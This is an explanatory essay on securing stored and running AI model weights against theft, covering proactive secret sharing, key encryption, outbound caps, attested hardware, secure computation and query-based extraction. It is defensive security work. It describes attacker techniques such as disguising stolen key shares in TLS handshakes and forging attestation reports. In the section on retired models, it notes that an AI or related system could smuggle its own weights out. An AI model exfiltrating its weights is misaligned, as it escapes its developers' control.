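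Servers 1 and 2 can recover the 14 and the 11 from their pieces and compute the key as 2·8 − 10 = 6. They then subtract 9 and 4 to get the original blocks. A longer file would need more pieces, but each server would still hold only one key share.

Krawczyk showed that this scheme is as secure as the cipher it uses. Suppose someone with too few shares could tell which of two files they came from. Given only an encrypted file, that person could cut it into pieces and make up random key shares, which would look like real ones. Without the key, they could then tell which of the two files had been encrypted, which a good cipher should prevent. The proof assumes a new key for every file, so an owner should use a new key for each version of the weights.

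The saving depends on the size of the file. *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* (2025) uses Krawczyk's method as a comparison, in an example where any two of three holders can rebuild a 128-byte secret. In an ordinary scheme, each holder stores 128 bytes. With Krawczyk's method, each would store 64 bytes of encrypted data and a 32-byte key share, which saves only a quarter. For a terabyte file, the key share is negligible, so the same arrangement would save almost half.

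A compromised server could return a false piece. Lists of hashes, like the lists of share fingerprints in Herzberg and colleagues' scheme, can expose this.

### Storage and refresh costs

The table compares this design with the two ways of sharing the whole file, for 1 TB of weights on seven servers with four shares needed for reconstruction. It leaves out commitments, hashes and encryption overhead.

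| | Whole file, ordinary refresh | Whole file, refresh from seeds | Encrypted file, shared key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in total | 7 TB | 7 TB | 1.75 TB |
| Sent per refresh | 42 TB | 13 kB | 1.3 kB |
| Rewritten by each server per refresh | 1 TB | 1 TB | 32 bytes |
| Sent to replace a lost server | 4 TB | 4 TB | 1 TB |
| Sent to a new committee | 28 TB | 16 TB | 1.75 TB |

Seeds already remove almost all of the refresh traffic, so sharing only a key mainly saves storage and disk work. Changing the committee is also simpler. The old servers reshare the key and either copy their encrypted pieces to the new servers or leave the pieces where they are.

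The key shares don't have to be stored on the same machines as the encrypted file. A server that holds only a 32-byte share can be a small, simple device with little software to attack, and an owner could afford more of them, from different suppliers and at more sites. This would help against weaknesses that several servers have in common, which caused most of the risk in the five-year example.

Network traffic no longer limits how often the servers can refresh their shares, but the risk of a failed refresh still does. If each refresh had a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the key, daily refreshes would carry a 17% risk of losing it within five years, and hourly refreshes would make the loss almost certain. A refresh that takes seconds should fail much less often than one that takes hours. Hourly refreshes also add little protection if the owner removes intruders only once a month.

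### Copies that never expire

Refreshing the key shares doesn't change the key, so an attacker can steal the encrypted file and the key years apart, in either order. The stolen key shares must all come from the same epoch, but it can be any epoch.

The owner can encrypt the weights again under a new key, have the servers share that key, and have them erase every share of the old one. An attacker who has an old copy of the file but not its key can then no longer get the key from current shares. But the old key still decrypts the old copy, and that key might survive in a forgotten backup, in a memory dump from a machine that once ran the model, or on four servers that failed to erase their shares. The new encryption also doesn't protect the old copy if someone breaks the cipher. Smith calls re-encryption clearly insufficient for this reason.

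Regular re-encryption restores a deadline for the attacker if the old keys are gone. With a new key every week, the attacker must copy 1 TB and get four key shares before the servers destroy that week's key. However, a machine has to hold the old and new keys while it processes the whole file, so weekly re-encryption would give the attacker 52 chances a year to steal the weights without collecting any shares.

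### How fast an attacker must copy

Suppose the seven servers refresh weekly and the owner never re-encrypts the file.

| | Whole file shared | Encrypted file, shared key |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk data to steal | 4 TB | 1 TB |
| Time available | One week | No limit, for example a year |
| Average rate | 6.6 MB per second | 32 kB per second |
| Also needed | Nothing | Four 32-byte key shares from one week |

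An attacker has to copy about 200 times as fast if the weights themselves are split into shares than if only the encryption key is, and has to be on four servers throughout the copying. If only the key is split, the attacker can copy the encrypted weights from one storage server and get the key by briefly visiting each of four servers in the same week, since the four key shares total 128 bytes.

The 6.6 MB per second applies to an attacker who has access to four share servers for only one week. An attacker who stayed on all four for a year, despite the weekly cleaning, could take a different section of the file each week, at a total rate of only about 127 kB per second.

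An attacker who controls four share servers at once can also combine the shares inside the owner's network and send out only the readable weights, which take up at most 1 TB and could take up much less. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that thieves could shrink readable weights at least sixteenfold with little loss if they briefly retrained the model afterwards. Shares and encrypted files hardly compress because they look random.

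Large shares help most against a failure that refresh can't address. Suppose a flaw in common software exposes all seven servers for four hours. An attacker has plenty of time to copy four key shares, and one who already has the encrypted file can then decrypt the weights. If the servers instead hold shares of the whole file, the attacker must copy 4 TB in those four hours, or 278 MB per second.

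### Limits on outgoing traffic

A cap on outgoing data works well with shares that expire. If the owner limits each server to 100 kB per second, an attacker can take about 60 GB of each share in a week, or 6% of it. The refresh then prevents the attacker from combining that data with anything stolen later. At the same speed, an attacker would need 116 days to take an encrypted copy from one server, but the data stolen first would still be usable at the end. Making that theft take five years would require a cap of about 6 kB per second.

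No practical cap on outbound data can stop the theft of a key share. An ordinary encrypted web connection opens with a 32-byte random number, the same size as a share, so an intruder could disguise a stolen share as that number.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for hardware that limits the data leaving a "Weight Enclave", the isolated network where machines have direct access to the weights. The draft notes that this assumes models much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and asks for other controls where that isn't so. Encryption keys are too small to meet this assumption. One control that would work for them is a device that stores the key share and carries out the refresh internally, so that an intruder on the server never sees the share.

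The draft also requires encrypted physical media for transfers above the cap. If an owner treated each share server as an enclave, the 42 TB of an ordinary refresh would have to move on disks, while the 1.3 kB needed to refresh a key would fit under almost any cap. But each disk that carries encrypted weights between sites holds another copy that someone could steal and keep.

RAND includes hardware-enforced output limits from SL4 upwards and reports a "heated debate" about them among its experts. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use. Harm to legitimate use is less of a concern for storage servers than for machines that answer customers all day, since a storage server rarely has to send out much data. But it does have to when the owner wants to load the model, so the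 limit must allow an exception that an attacker could try to exploit.

### Whether to trust the cipher

Even if the key never leaks, someone might eventually break the encryption. People who design archives worry about this because their data may have to stay secret for a lifetime. Smith points to DES and MD5, a cipher and a hash function that were once standard and are now obsolete. Nobody can prove that AES won't be broken too, because a proof would have to settle a harder question than whether P equals NP, which is itself unsolved.

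*PROPYLA* (Geihs, Karvelas and colleagues, 2018) explains why secrecy is harder to maintain than integrity. An owner can protect a document's integrity indefinitely by adding a stronger signature each time before the old one becomes weak, but cannot add stronger encryption to a copy that an attacker already has. *PROPYLA* therefore stores data with secret sharing that makes no assumptions about an attacker's computing power, and suggests quantum key distribution with one-time pads for communication.

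The case for encryption rests largely on AES's record. According to Smith, cryptologists tend to regard the security of such ciphers as more or less a solved problem. A billion computers that each tested a billion keys per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try every 256-bit key. Grover's algorithm, run on a quantum computer, would reduce the search to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would still take 10²² years at a billion steps per second. The main risk is an unexpected flaw in the cipher or, more likely, careless handling of the key.

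Sharing the whole file rarely avoids this dependence on a cipher. Krawczyk observed that most systems built on perfect secret sharing are in practice only as secure as their encryption, because the dealer encrypts the shares to deliver them. Smith's own proposed archive assumes ordinary encrypted connections between the servers. An attacker who records the delivery of four shares and later breaks the cipher can recover the weights without breaking into any server.

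The owner can remove that weakness by delivering the first shares on disks by hand. An eavesdropper who later decrypts recorded refresh messages can combine shares from different epochs, but still has to steal four 1 TB shares. With an encrypted file, the same eavesdropper needs only one 1 TB copy. Sharing the file therefore keeps some advantage even if the cipher fails. It loses that advantage if the servers send the shares to a new committee over the network, because the resharing messages contain everything needed to rebuild the file.

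An owner who chooses encryption can apply two unrelated ciphers, one on top of the other, with separate keys, so that an attacker would have to break both. Smith cites ArchiveSafeLT, an archive design that layers encryption this way. The extra layer adds little work for 1 TB, but the owner has to add it before anyone steals a copy.

Smith also suggests a use for secret-shared archives that supports sharing the key instead of the weights. If a government encrypts petabytes of classified files, the keys become as valuable as all the files together, and they are small enough to secret-share with negligible overhead.

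### How long weights stay worth stealing

*PROPYLA* is meant for health records, land registries and similar data that must stay secret for decades or centuries. Model weights probably lose most of their commercial value within a few years, as newer models overtake them. Their value for misuse also falls once anyone can download an equally capable model. AISI found that open-weight models matched closed ones from four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks, which suggests that this can happen quickly for at least one kind of ability.

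Some weights may stay sensitive for longer. A state might want an old model to study how its developer trained it. Weights can also reveal parts of their training data, so a model trained on confidential medical records may need protection for as long as the records themselves. If open models stopped keeping up with closed ones, or developers stopped releasing them, the most dangerous abilities could remain scarce for many years.

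For a model that must stay secret for five to ten years, exposure of the key seems much more likely than a sudden break of AES, so the owner gains more from protecting and replacing the key than from avoiding encryption. The archive researchers' case against encryption is stronger for data that must stay secret for 50 years.

### Published practice

At least one vendor, PRIVATE.ME, offers to split model weights. Its *Xguard* cuts a model into 4 MB chunks and divides each into shares held by different storage providers, for example so that any two of three shares can rebuild the chunk. In the vendor's own benchmarks, it runs at about 175 MB per second, so 1 TB would take roughly an hour and a half. With three providers, the shares together take up three times as much space as the model.

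The software has two functions, one for splitting the weights and one for rebuilding them. It cannot refresh the shares without rebuilding the model, so its secret sharing is not proactive. An attacker can still combine shares stolen in different years, unless the owner rebuilt the model and split it again between the thefts.

PRIVATE.ME claims that a single share reveals nothing, but its own description contradicts this. Each share comes with a fingerprint of the original chunk and the key for computing that fingerprint, so a thief with one share could check a guess about the chunk's contents. Nobody can guess 4 MB of unknown weights, but if a company had adapted a public model, the thief could find out which chunks it had left unchanged. The vendor also lists AES-256 as breakable by quantum computers, which is misleading given how long Grover's algorithm would take.

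Commercial storage systems have combined encryption and dispersal for years. Smith traces one version, AONT-RS, to the Cleversafe storage system, whose maker IBM later bought. AONT-RS masks the key with a hash of the encrypted data and stores it alongside the file, so anyone with enough pieces can recover both. The owner does not have to manage keys, but there is no separately shared key to refresh, so an attacker can still combine pieces stolen years apart.

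Published guidance for AI companies puts more emphasis on hardware and access rules. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires each AI chip in an enclave to keep its keys in a dedicated secure component that the host computer cannot read. It also requires two people to authorize critical operations on the weights. The draft's listed contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse all of it.

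RAND recommends concentrating all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. An owner could follow this advice and still spread key shares and encrypted pieces over seven sites, as long as readable weights exist only on the monitored systems. At SL5, RAND also calls for an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out any alternative way to retrieve a key. The owner therefore could not keep a spare copy of the key in a safe, and losing four of the seven key shares would make the encrypted weights permanently unreadable.

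## What happens when the weights must be used

Refreshing the shares protects a model in storage. To run or train it in the ordinary way, the owner has to load readable weights into the memory of the machines doing the computation, whether the servers hold shares of the whole file or only of its encryption key. An attacker who controls one of those machines while the weights are loaded can copy them, and the earlier refreshes no longer protect the model.

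### Using a key without rebuilding it

A signing key avoids this problem because the servers can use it together while it stays in shares. Some signature schemes, such as BLS, turn the message into a number and raise that number to the power of the secret key. Suppose the key is 5, the servers hold the shares 8, 11 and 14, and the message becomes the number 9. The signature is 9⁵ = 30, using the same modulo-103 arithmetic as in the commitment examples.

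Servers 1 and 2 can produce this signature without revealing their shares. As in resharing, server 1 doubles its share and gets 16, while server 2 multiplies its share by −1 and gets 6 (modulo 17). Working modulo 103, server 1 publishes 9¹⁶ = 23 and server 2 publishes 9⁶ = 64. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the signature is 23 · 64 = 1,472, which is 30 modulo 103. As with Feldman's commitments, nobody can feasibly recover the 16 from the published 23 as long as discrete logarithms are hard to compute.

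*Pivot* applies the same principle to a key that turns a client's private input into a random-looking value. The client disguises the input, the servers apply their shares to it in turn, and the client removes the disguise from the result. The servers also generate the key jointly, so it never exists in one place, even at the start.

An intruder on a machine that requests signatures can misuse the key while they have access but cannot copy it, and the servers can limit or refuse requests. An intruder on a machine that runs a language model, however, can copy the weights and keep them after losing access.

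Servers can sign jointly because a signature takes only one simple operation with the key. A language model multiplies its input by billions of weights for every token, and between the multiplications it applies functions that the servers can't compute by simply applying them to each share separately.

### Storage servers and running copies

In the five-year example, monthly refresh reduced the risk of theft from seven share servers to 0.002%. Suppose the owner also runs the model on one machine, which has the same 1% monthly chance of a break-in as each share server. Over five years, an attacker gets into that machine with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%. The total risk of theft is therefore about 45%, however often the servers refresh their shares.

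A large service may run a thousand copies of a model. Suppose each copy runs on its own machine, and each machine has a 0.01% monthly chance of a break-in, a hundredth of the chance for a share server. If the break-ins are independent, an attacker gets at least one copy within five years with probability 1 − 0.9999^60,000, or 99.8%. To reduce this to 1%, the owner would have to cut each machine's monthly risk to about one in six million.

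Assuming independence is pessimistic here. Common weaknesses help an attacker who needs several shares, but a thief who already has one running copy gains nothing from a second. If all thousand machines fell to the same attacks, the five-year risk would be that of a single machine, or 0.6%. The true figure is between 0.6% and 99.8%, and even the lower end is 300 times the risk from storage.

Limits on outgoing traffic can slow the theft, but readable weights, like an encrypted copy, do not expire at the next refresh.

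### How often different models are needed

The value of refreshing the shares depends mostly on how much time the model spends in readable form.

| Use | When the weights are readable | What the shares protect |
|---|---|---|
| In service | All the time, on many machines | The stored master copy |
| In training or testing | Most of the time, usually on fewer machines | Saved versions between sessions |
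| Backup | During a recovery | The backup, almost all the time |
| Retired | During occasional research, or never | The model for most of its remaining life |

The owner of a model in service can reassemble the weights once and copy them to the other machines inside a guarded network. The share servers then have little to do, and a thief would attack the running copies instead.

Training changes the weights at every step, so the training machines hold them in readable form for weeks or months. Developers also save intermediate versions, which they could split into shares. A finished model awaiting release could also stay in shares between tests. Its risk would then depend mainly on the number of test sessions and the security of the machines that run them.

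Storing a backup as shares lets the owner prepare for losing the weights without creating another readable copy to steal, though it does not make the running copies safer. The servers can check the backup by comparing their shares with commitments or hashes, so the owner doesn't have to reassemble the model.

Refreshing shares is most useful for the weights of retired models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models deployed for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It said it has to retire old models because the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number, but it wants to be able to bring them back. It also cited research on past models as a reason to keep the weights. According to Anthropic's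 *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, on 5 January 2026.

The 2025 commitment does not specify how Anthropic stores the weights. Proactive secret sharing suits weights kept for decades, since an attacker has that long to collect shares and the owner rarely needs the model. Each research session would still require reassembling the weights, which adds more risk than five years of storage unless the chance of theft during the session is below one in 50,000. Ten sessions with a 0.1% chance of theft each would add about 1%, or 500 times the risk from five years of storage. An owner could reduce this risk by bringing the shares on disks to a machine without a network connection and destroying the machine's drives afterwards.

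*On model weight preservation*, an essay about Anthropic's commitment, argues that keeping the weights could be reckless if the company had shut a model down because of dangerous capabilities, for example in biological weapons. An outsider could steal them, or the AI or a related system could smuggle them out. The essay concludes that Anthropic should not keep its promise in that case. Storing the model in shares would reduce the danger but not remove it, since anyone who controlled four of the seven servers could still rebuild the model. It would also make the model easier to destroy later, because erasing any four shares is enough.

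### Multiplying numbers that stay in shares

Servers can in principle use secure multiparty computation to run a model without reassembling its weights. The servers hold shares of the weights and of the user's input, compute shares of the answer, and send these shares to the user, who combines them.

Servers can add two shared numbers by adding their shares, as they do in every refresh. To multiply two shared numbers, they can use a method that Donald Beaver published in 1991. It requires two random numbers that none of the servers knows, along with their product, all in shares. Suppose the servers want to multiply a weight of 5 by an input of 4, working modulo 17:

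| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 8 | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| Input | 6 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Random number *A* | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Random number *B* | 8 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Product *AB* | 10 | 14 | 1 | 6 |

1. Each server subtracts its share of *A* from its share of the weight and publishes the result. The results are 5, 7 and 9, which reveal that the weight minus *A* is 3.
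2. Each server subtracts its share of *B* from its share of the input and publishes the result. The results are 15, 12 and 9, which reveal that the input minus *B* is 1.
3. Each server takes its share of *AB*, adds 3 times its share of *B* and 1 times its share of *A*, and then adds 3 · 1. The servers get 40, 60 and 12, which are 6, 9 and 12 modulo 17.

The new shares lie on the line 3 + 3*x*, so they encode 3. This is correct because 5 · 4 = 20, which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 17. The method works because the weight is *A* + 3 and the input is *B* + 1, so their product is *AB* + 3*B* + *A* + 3.

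The published 3 and 1 reveal nothing about the weight or the input as long as *A* and *B* stay secret. But anyone who knows that *A* is 2 can add it to the published 3 to get the weight, 5. Whoever prepares the random numbers is therefore another target for a thief. The servers can instead prepare them jointly, which takes more work. As in a refresh, each weight needs its own random number.

Proactive secret sharing extends naturally to this kind of computing. Falk and colleagues explain that if each round of the computation takes place within one epoch, the attacker can't move to other servers during the round. The usual security proof for a fixed set of compromised servers then applies to the round, and refreshing the shares protects the data from one epoch to the next. The servers must refresh or erase everything they keep between epochs, including the intermediate results of an unfinished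 conversation.

### The cost of running a language model on shares

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplication and addition. The other functions are harder to compute on shares. For example, the softmax function, which sets how much attention each earlier token gets, usually requires finding the largest number in a list. The servers have to do this without learning any of the numbers.

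*Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* (Zhao and Fang, 2026) reduces this work by exploiting a pattern in the numbers that go into these functions. Most lie in a narrow range, but a few are far larger and force the protocol to handle a much wider one. Many of these outliers occur where a period, a line break or the start-of-text marker first appears. Putting such tokens in front of the user's prompt confines most of the outliers to known positions, so simpler formulas are accurate enough for the numbers at other positions.

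*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses function secret sharing. Two servers receive keys that each encode part of a function, such as a test of whether a number is below a limit. The servers apply their keys to the same masked number, and their results combine to give the answer. This reduces traffic while the model runs, but the servers need many new keys for every run.

| System | Model | Work measured | Time | Data |
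|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrypTen, as tested by Zhao and Fang | Llama2-7B | One token after a 512-token prompt | 429 s | 702 GB of traffic |
| Zhao and Fang | Llama2-7B | One token after a 512-token prompt | 194 s | 261 GB of traffic |
| CrypTen, as tested by Zhao and Fang | Mixtral 8x7B | One token after a 512-token prompt | 1,104 s | 1,611 GB of traffic |
| Zhao and Fang | Mixtral 8x7B | One token after a 512-token prompt | 668 s | 985 GB of traffic |
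| Ma and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | A run over 64 tokens | 10.6 s | 160 GB of single-use keys |

Without protection, Llama2-7B takes less than a second for a 64-token prompt. Research has made progress since *PUMA* (2023) advertised inference with a model of similar size "in five minutes". But all these models are small compared with the 1 TB file in the earlier calculations. Mistral's Large 4 activates about four times as many parameters per token as Mixtral 8x7B. If time and traffic grew in proportion, Zhao and Fang's system would need about 45 minutes and 4 TB of traffic to produce the first token after a 512-token prompt. Later tokens would take less, because the servers would not have to process the prompt again.

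Memory is another obstacle, because systems of this kind often represent each number with 64 bits. If a model has one byte per parameter, each server's share would need eight times as much memory as the model.

The published tests also do not cover the protection that an owner of secret weights needs. In Zhao and Fang's setting, the model provider is one of the two parties and supplies the weights, so the protocol hides them from the user but not from a thief on the provider's machine. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default and hide only the prompts, although their method also works with secret-shared weights. The largest recent example, *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026), lets a client run Llama 2-70B with 179 megabytes of local storage, but it also assumes public weights because it is designed for models that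 anyone can download.

Every server must hold only shares to protect the weights from thieves. With two servers, losing either one destroys the model. Both the Zhao and Fang system and FuseFSS assume that the parties follow the protocol and that a trusted dealer prepares the random material. An owner who expects intruders to tamper with servers would need extra checks or more servers, so the times in the table are probably optimistic for this purpose.

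If the model runs on shares, a thief who compromises at most *t* servers per epoch cannot obtain the weights, even while the model is running. Refreshing the shares then protects the weights from the moment the owner first shares them, which is more than it offers in any design that reassembles the model. But the model has usually been trained before then, on machines that held readable weights. At present speeds, running a model on shares might suit researchers who want to ask a retired model a few short questions, but not a public service.

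### Dividing the model and changing its parts

Another approach, which takes less computation, divides a model's layers among several machines, so that each holds some of the weights in readable form but none holds them all. Companies already divide large models this way to fit them into memory. Each machine runs its layers on the previous machine's output and passes on the results. An attacker could still copy the parts one at a time over several months.

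*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that regularly changes the parts of a model so that copies from different times do not fit together. The method is designed for strangers who train and run a model together over the internet, where someone could try to collect every part by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names.

In the simplest case, one machine multiplies its input by 3 and the next multiplies the result by 4, so together they multiply by 12. The machines agree on a random number, say 2. The first machine multiplies its weight by 2 and the second divides its own by 2, which leaves them with 6 and 2. At the next change they use 5, and the weights become 30 and 0.4. The product is still 12. An attacker who copied the 3 at the beginning and the 0.4 at the end would have a model that multiplies by 1.2.

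To repair the stolen model, the attacker would need to know that the changes combine to a factor of 10. It would be easy to try different factors if they were single numbers, but in a real model the machines multiply by matrices. For Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models in the tests, each change uses a random matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, or about 4 million numbers. The machines normally use orthogonal matrices, which keep rounding errors small because they rotate or reflect the data without stretching it. The machines must discard each matrix after using it.

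The method relies on the change happening between two machines, where one part ends with a multiplication and the next begins with one. Layers that rescale the numbers in between need an extra matrix to track the changes. Transformers, the usual design for language models, also have connections that carry data past a layer unchanged. These help the defender because they tie each part to the changes on both sides of it.

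Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to the weights of two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. With 32-bit numbers, the models predicted text as well as before. With 16-bit numbers, rounding errors accumulated until the models became unusable, unless each machine kept a more precise copy on disk and applied the changes to that. Changing the weights every 30 seconds increased response time by about 3%, network traffic by 0.1% and GPU memory use by 10%. Training small GPT-2 models this way took 1.6% longer and gave almost the same results.

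The attacker now has to copy every part within three consecutive changes, which take about a minute and a half. Long and colleagues' formula shows how well this works if the network assigns machines to parts at random. Suppose the model has 20 parts, each running on ten machines, and the machines make a million changes, which takes nearly a year.

| Share of machines that the attacker controls | Chance of obtaining the whole model |
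|---|---|
| 1% | 2 in a million |
| 2% | 13% |
| 5% | Almost certain |

Without the changes, an attacker with even 1% of the machines would almost certainly succeed. In a service that runs a thousand copies of the model, and so has a thousand machines per part instead of ten, an attacker with only 0.1% of the machines would almost certainly succeed even with the changes. An owner could avoid that by using different random matrices for each copy, because an attacker would then have to collect all 20 parts of the same copy.

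A company's machines usually run the same software, so one flaw could expose all 20 parts of a copy at once. An intruder who stays on a machine sees every random matrix the machine exchanges with its neighbors. Intruders who stayed on every second machine would therefore know all the changes and could copy the remaining parts one by one, however slowly.

Long and colleagues examined two ways to combine parts from different times. An attacker who sees the numbers that pass between two parts both times can calculate the missing matrix if the model processes the same input. The researchers consider this impractical and easy to prevent. But an attacker could open an account with a public service and submit the same text twice, so the owner would depend on those preventive measures.

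In the other attack, they put together mismatched parts of Llama 3.2 1B and retrained the result. At first it predicted text no better than a model with random weights. Bringing it to a fixed level of quality took at least 60% of the training needed to reach that level from scratch. That figure comes from one small model and one retraining method. A thief might need less training if they trained only the matrices that connect the parts, because those contain far fewer numbers than the whole model.

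All the tests simulated the network on a single machine, and Long and colleagues did not test side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. The method has no equivalent of the proof that *t* shares reveal nothing, because every part contains real weights in altered form. But the machines can run the model at nearly full speed and replace their parts every 30 seconds. Someone who controls all the machines that run one copy can still take the whole model, as can anyone who finds a copy from before the owner split it up.

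### Releasing the key only to attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, which the chip encrypts and isolates from the rest of the machine. Even an administrator of the machine should not be able to read it. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment (TEE). An owner who has encrypted the weights and shared the key among seven servers can have those servers release their shares only to such an environment, after checking which program it is running. This check is called attestation:

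1. The protected program starts and generates a new pair of keys.
2. Each share server sends it a random number.
3. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs a report that contains the hash, the program's public key and the random numbers. It signs with a private key that only genuine chips from the manufacturer should have.
4. Each share server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs.
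5. If everything matches, the server encrypts its key share with the program's public key and sends it.
6. The program combines four shares, decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model.

The random numbers prevent an attacker from reusing an old report. Because the report contains the public key, nobody outside the protected program can decrypt the shares.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compares ways to protect running language models and concludes that TEEs are currently the only practical one. Their speed depends on where the protected memory is. *SpliTEE* (2026) tested two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters and found that running a whole model in a protected area of the CPU took 14 times as long as running it on an unprotected GPU. The same kind of CPU took 13 times as long without protection, so almost all of the slowdown comes from giving up the GPU.

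*SpliTEE* therefore leaves part of the work to an unprotected GPU and adds noise to hide the user's data. For an 800-token answer from the larger model, this reduced the time from 83 seconds to at most 36. But a GPU that multiplies by the weights normally has to hold them in readable form, so this approach is better suited to protecting prompts than weights. Some recent data-center GPUs have a protected mode, which lets the owner keep the weights on the GPU without exposing them. This mode typically slows large models by a few percent.

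TEEs protect mainly against attacks from outside the protected program. Attestation shows which program is running, but that program may have flaws. Software that runs a language model is complex and processes text from strangers, and an attacker who takes control of it can read the weights. An attacker could also get a malicious version onto the list of approved programs, for example by bribing the list's maintainers.

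The hardware also has weaknesses. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated the protection of widely used chips by placing devices between the processor and its memory. In some cases they recovered the private keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can run any program on an ordinary computer and produce a report that looks genuine. All seven share servers would accept the report because they rely on the same manufacturer's signature, and the attacker would receive enough shares to rebuild the key split among them without breaking into any server.

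An owner should therefore treat attested hardware as an additional barrier and still guard the machines physically. Each share server can also keep a list of the individual chips the owner has bought and reject attestation reports from any others. A stolen attestation key is then useful only if it comes from one of the owner's chips. As with new committee members, people at several sites could approve each addition to the lists.

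Refresh still protects the key shares against slow theft from the seven servers, but it doesn't protect an environment that has already received the key. An attacker who breaks into that environment, or uses a back door built in by the manufacturer, gets the weights and a key that opens every copy encrypted with it. The owner can limit how many copies a stolen key opens by using a different key for each group of machines.

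### Copying a model through its outputs

None of these methods prevents someone from copying a model's behavior by asking it questions and training another model on the answers. Long and colleagues list examples of such attacks going back to 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues copied models through the interfaces companies offer customers. Later researchers extended the approach to language and translation models.

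An attacker who copies a model by querying it usually gets an imitation rather than the original weights. But Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that a limited number of queries can also reveal the layer of a language model that converts its internal results into scores for the next token. Both attacks need only the model's answers, so splitting the weights into shares, dividing them among machines or keeping them inside protected hardware doesn't prevent either one. The owner has to counter these attacks at the service, for example by limiting the number of queries and returning less detailed results.
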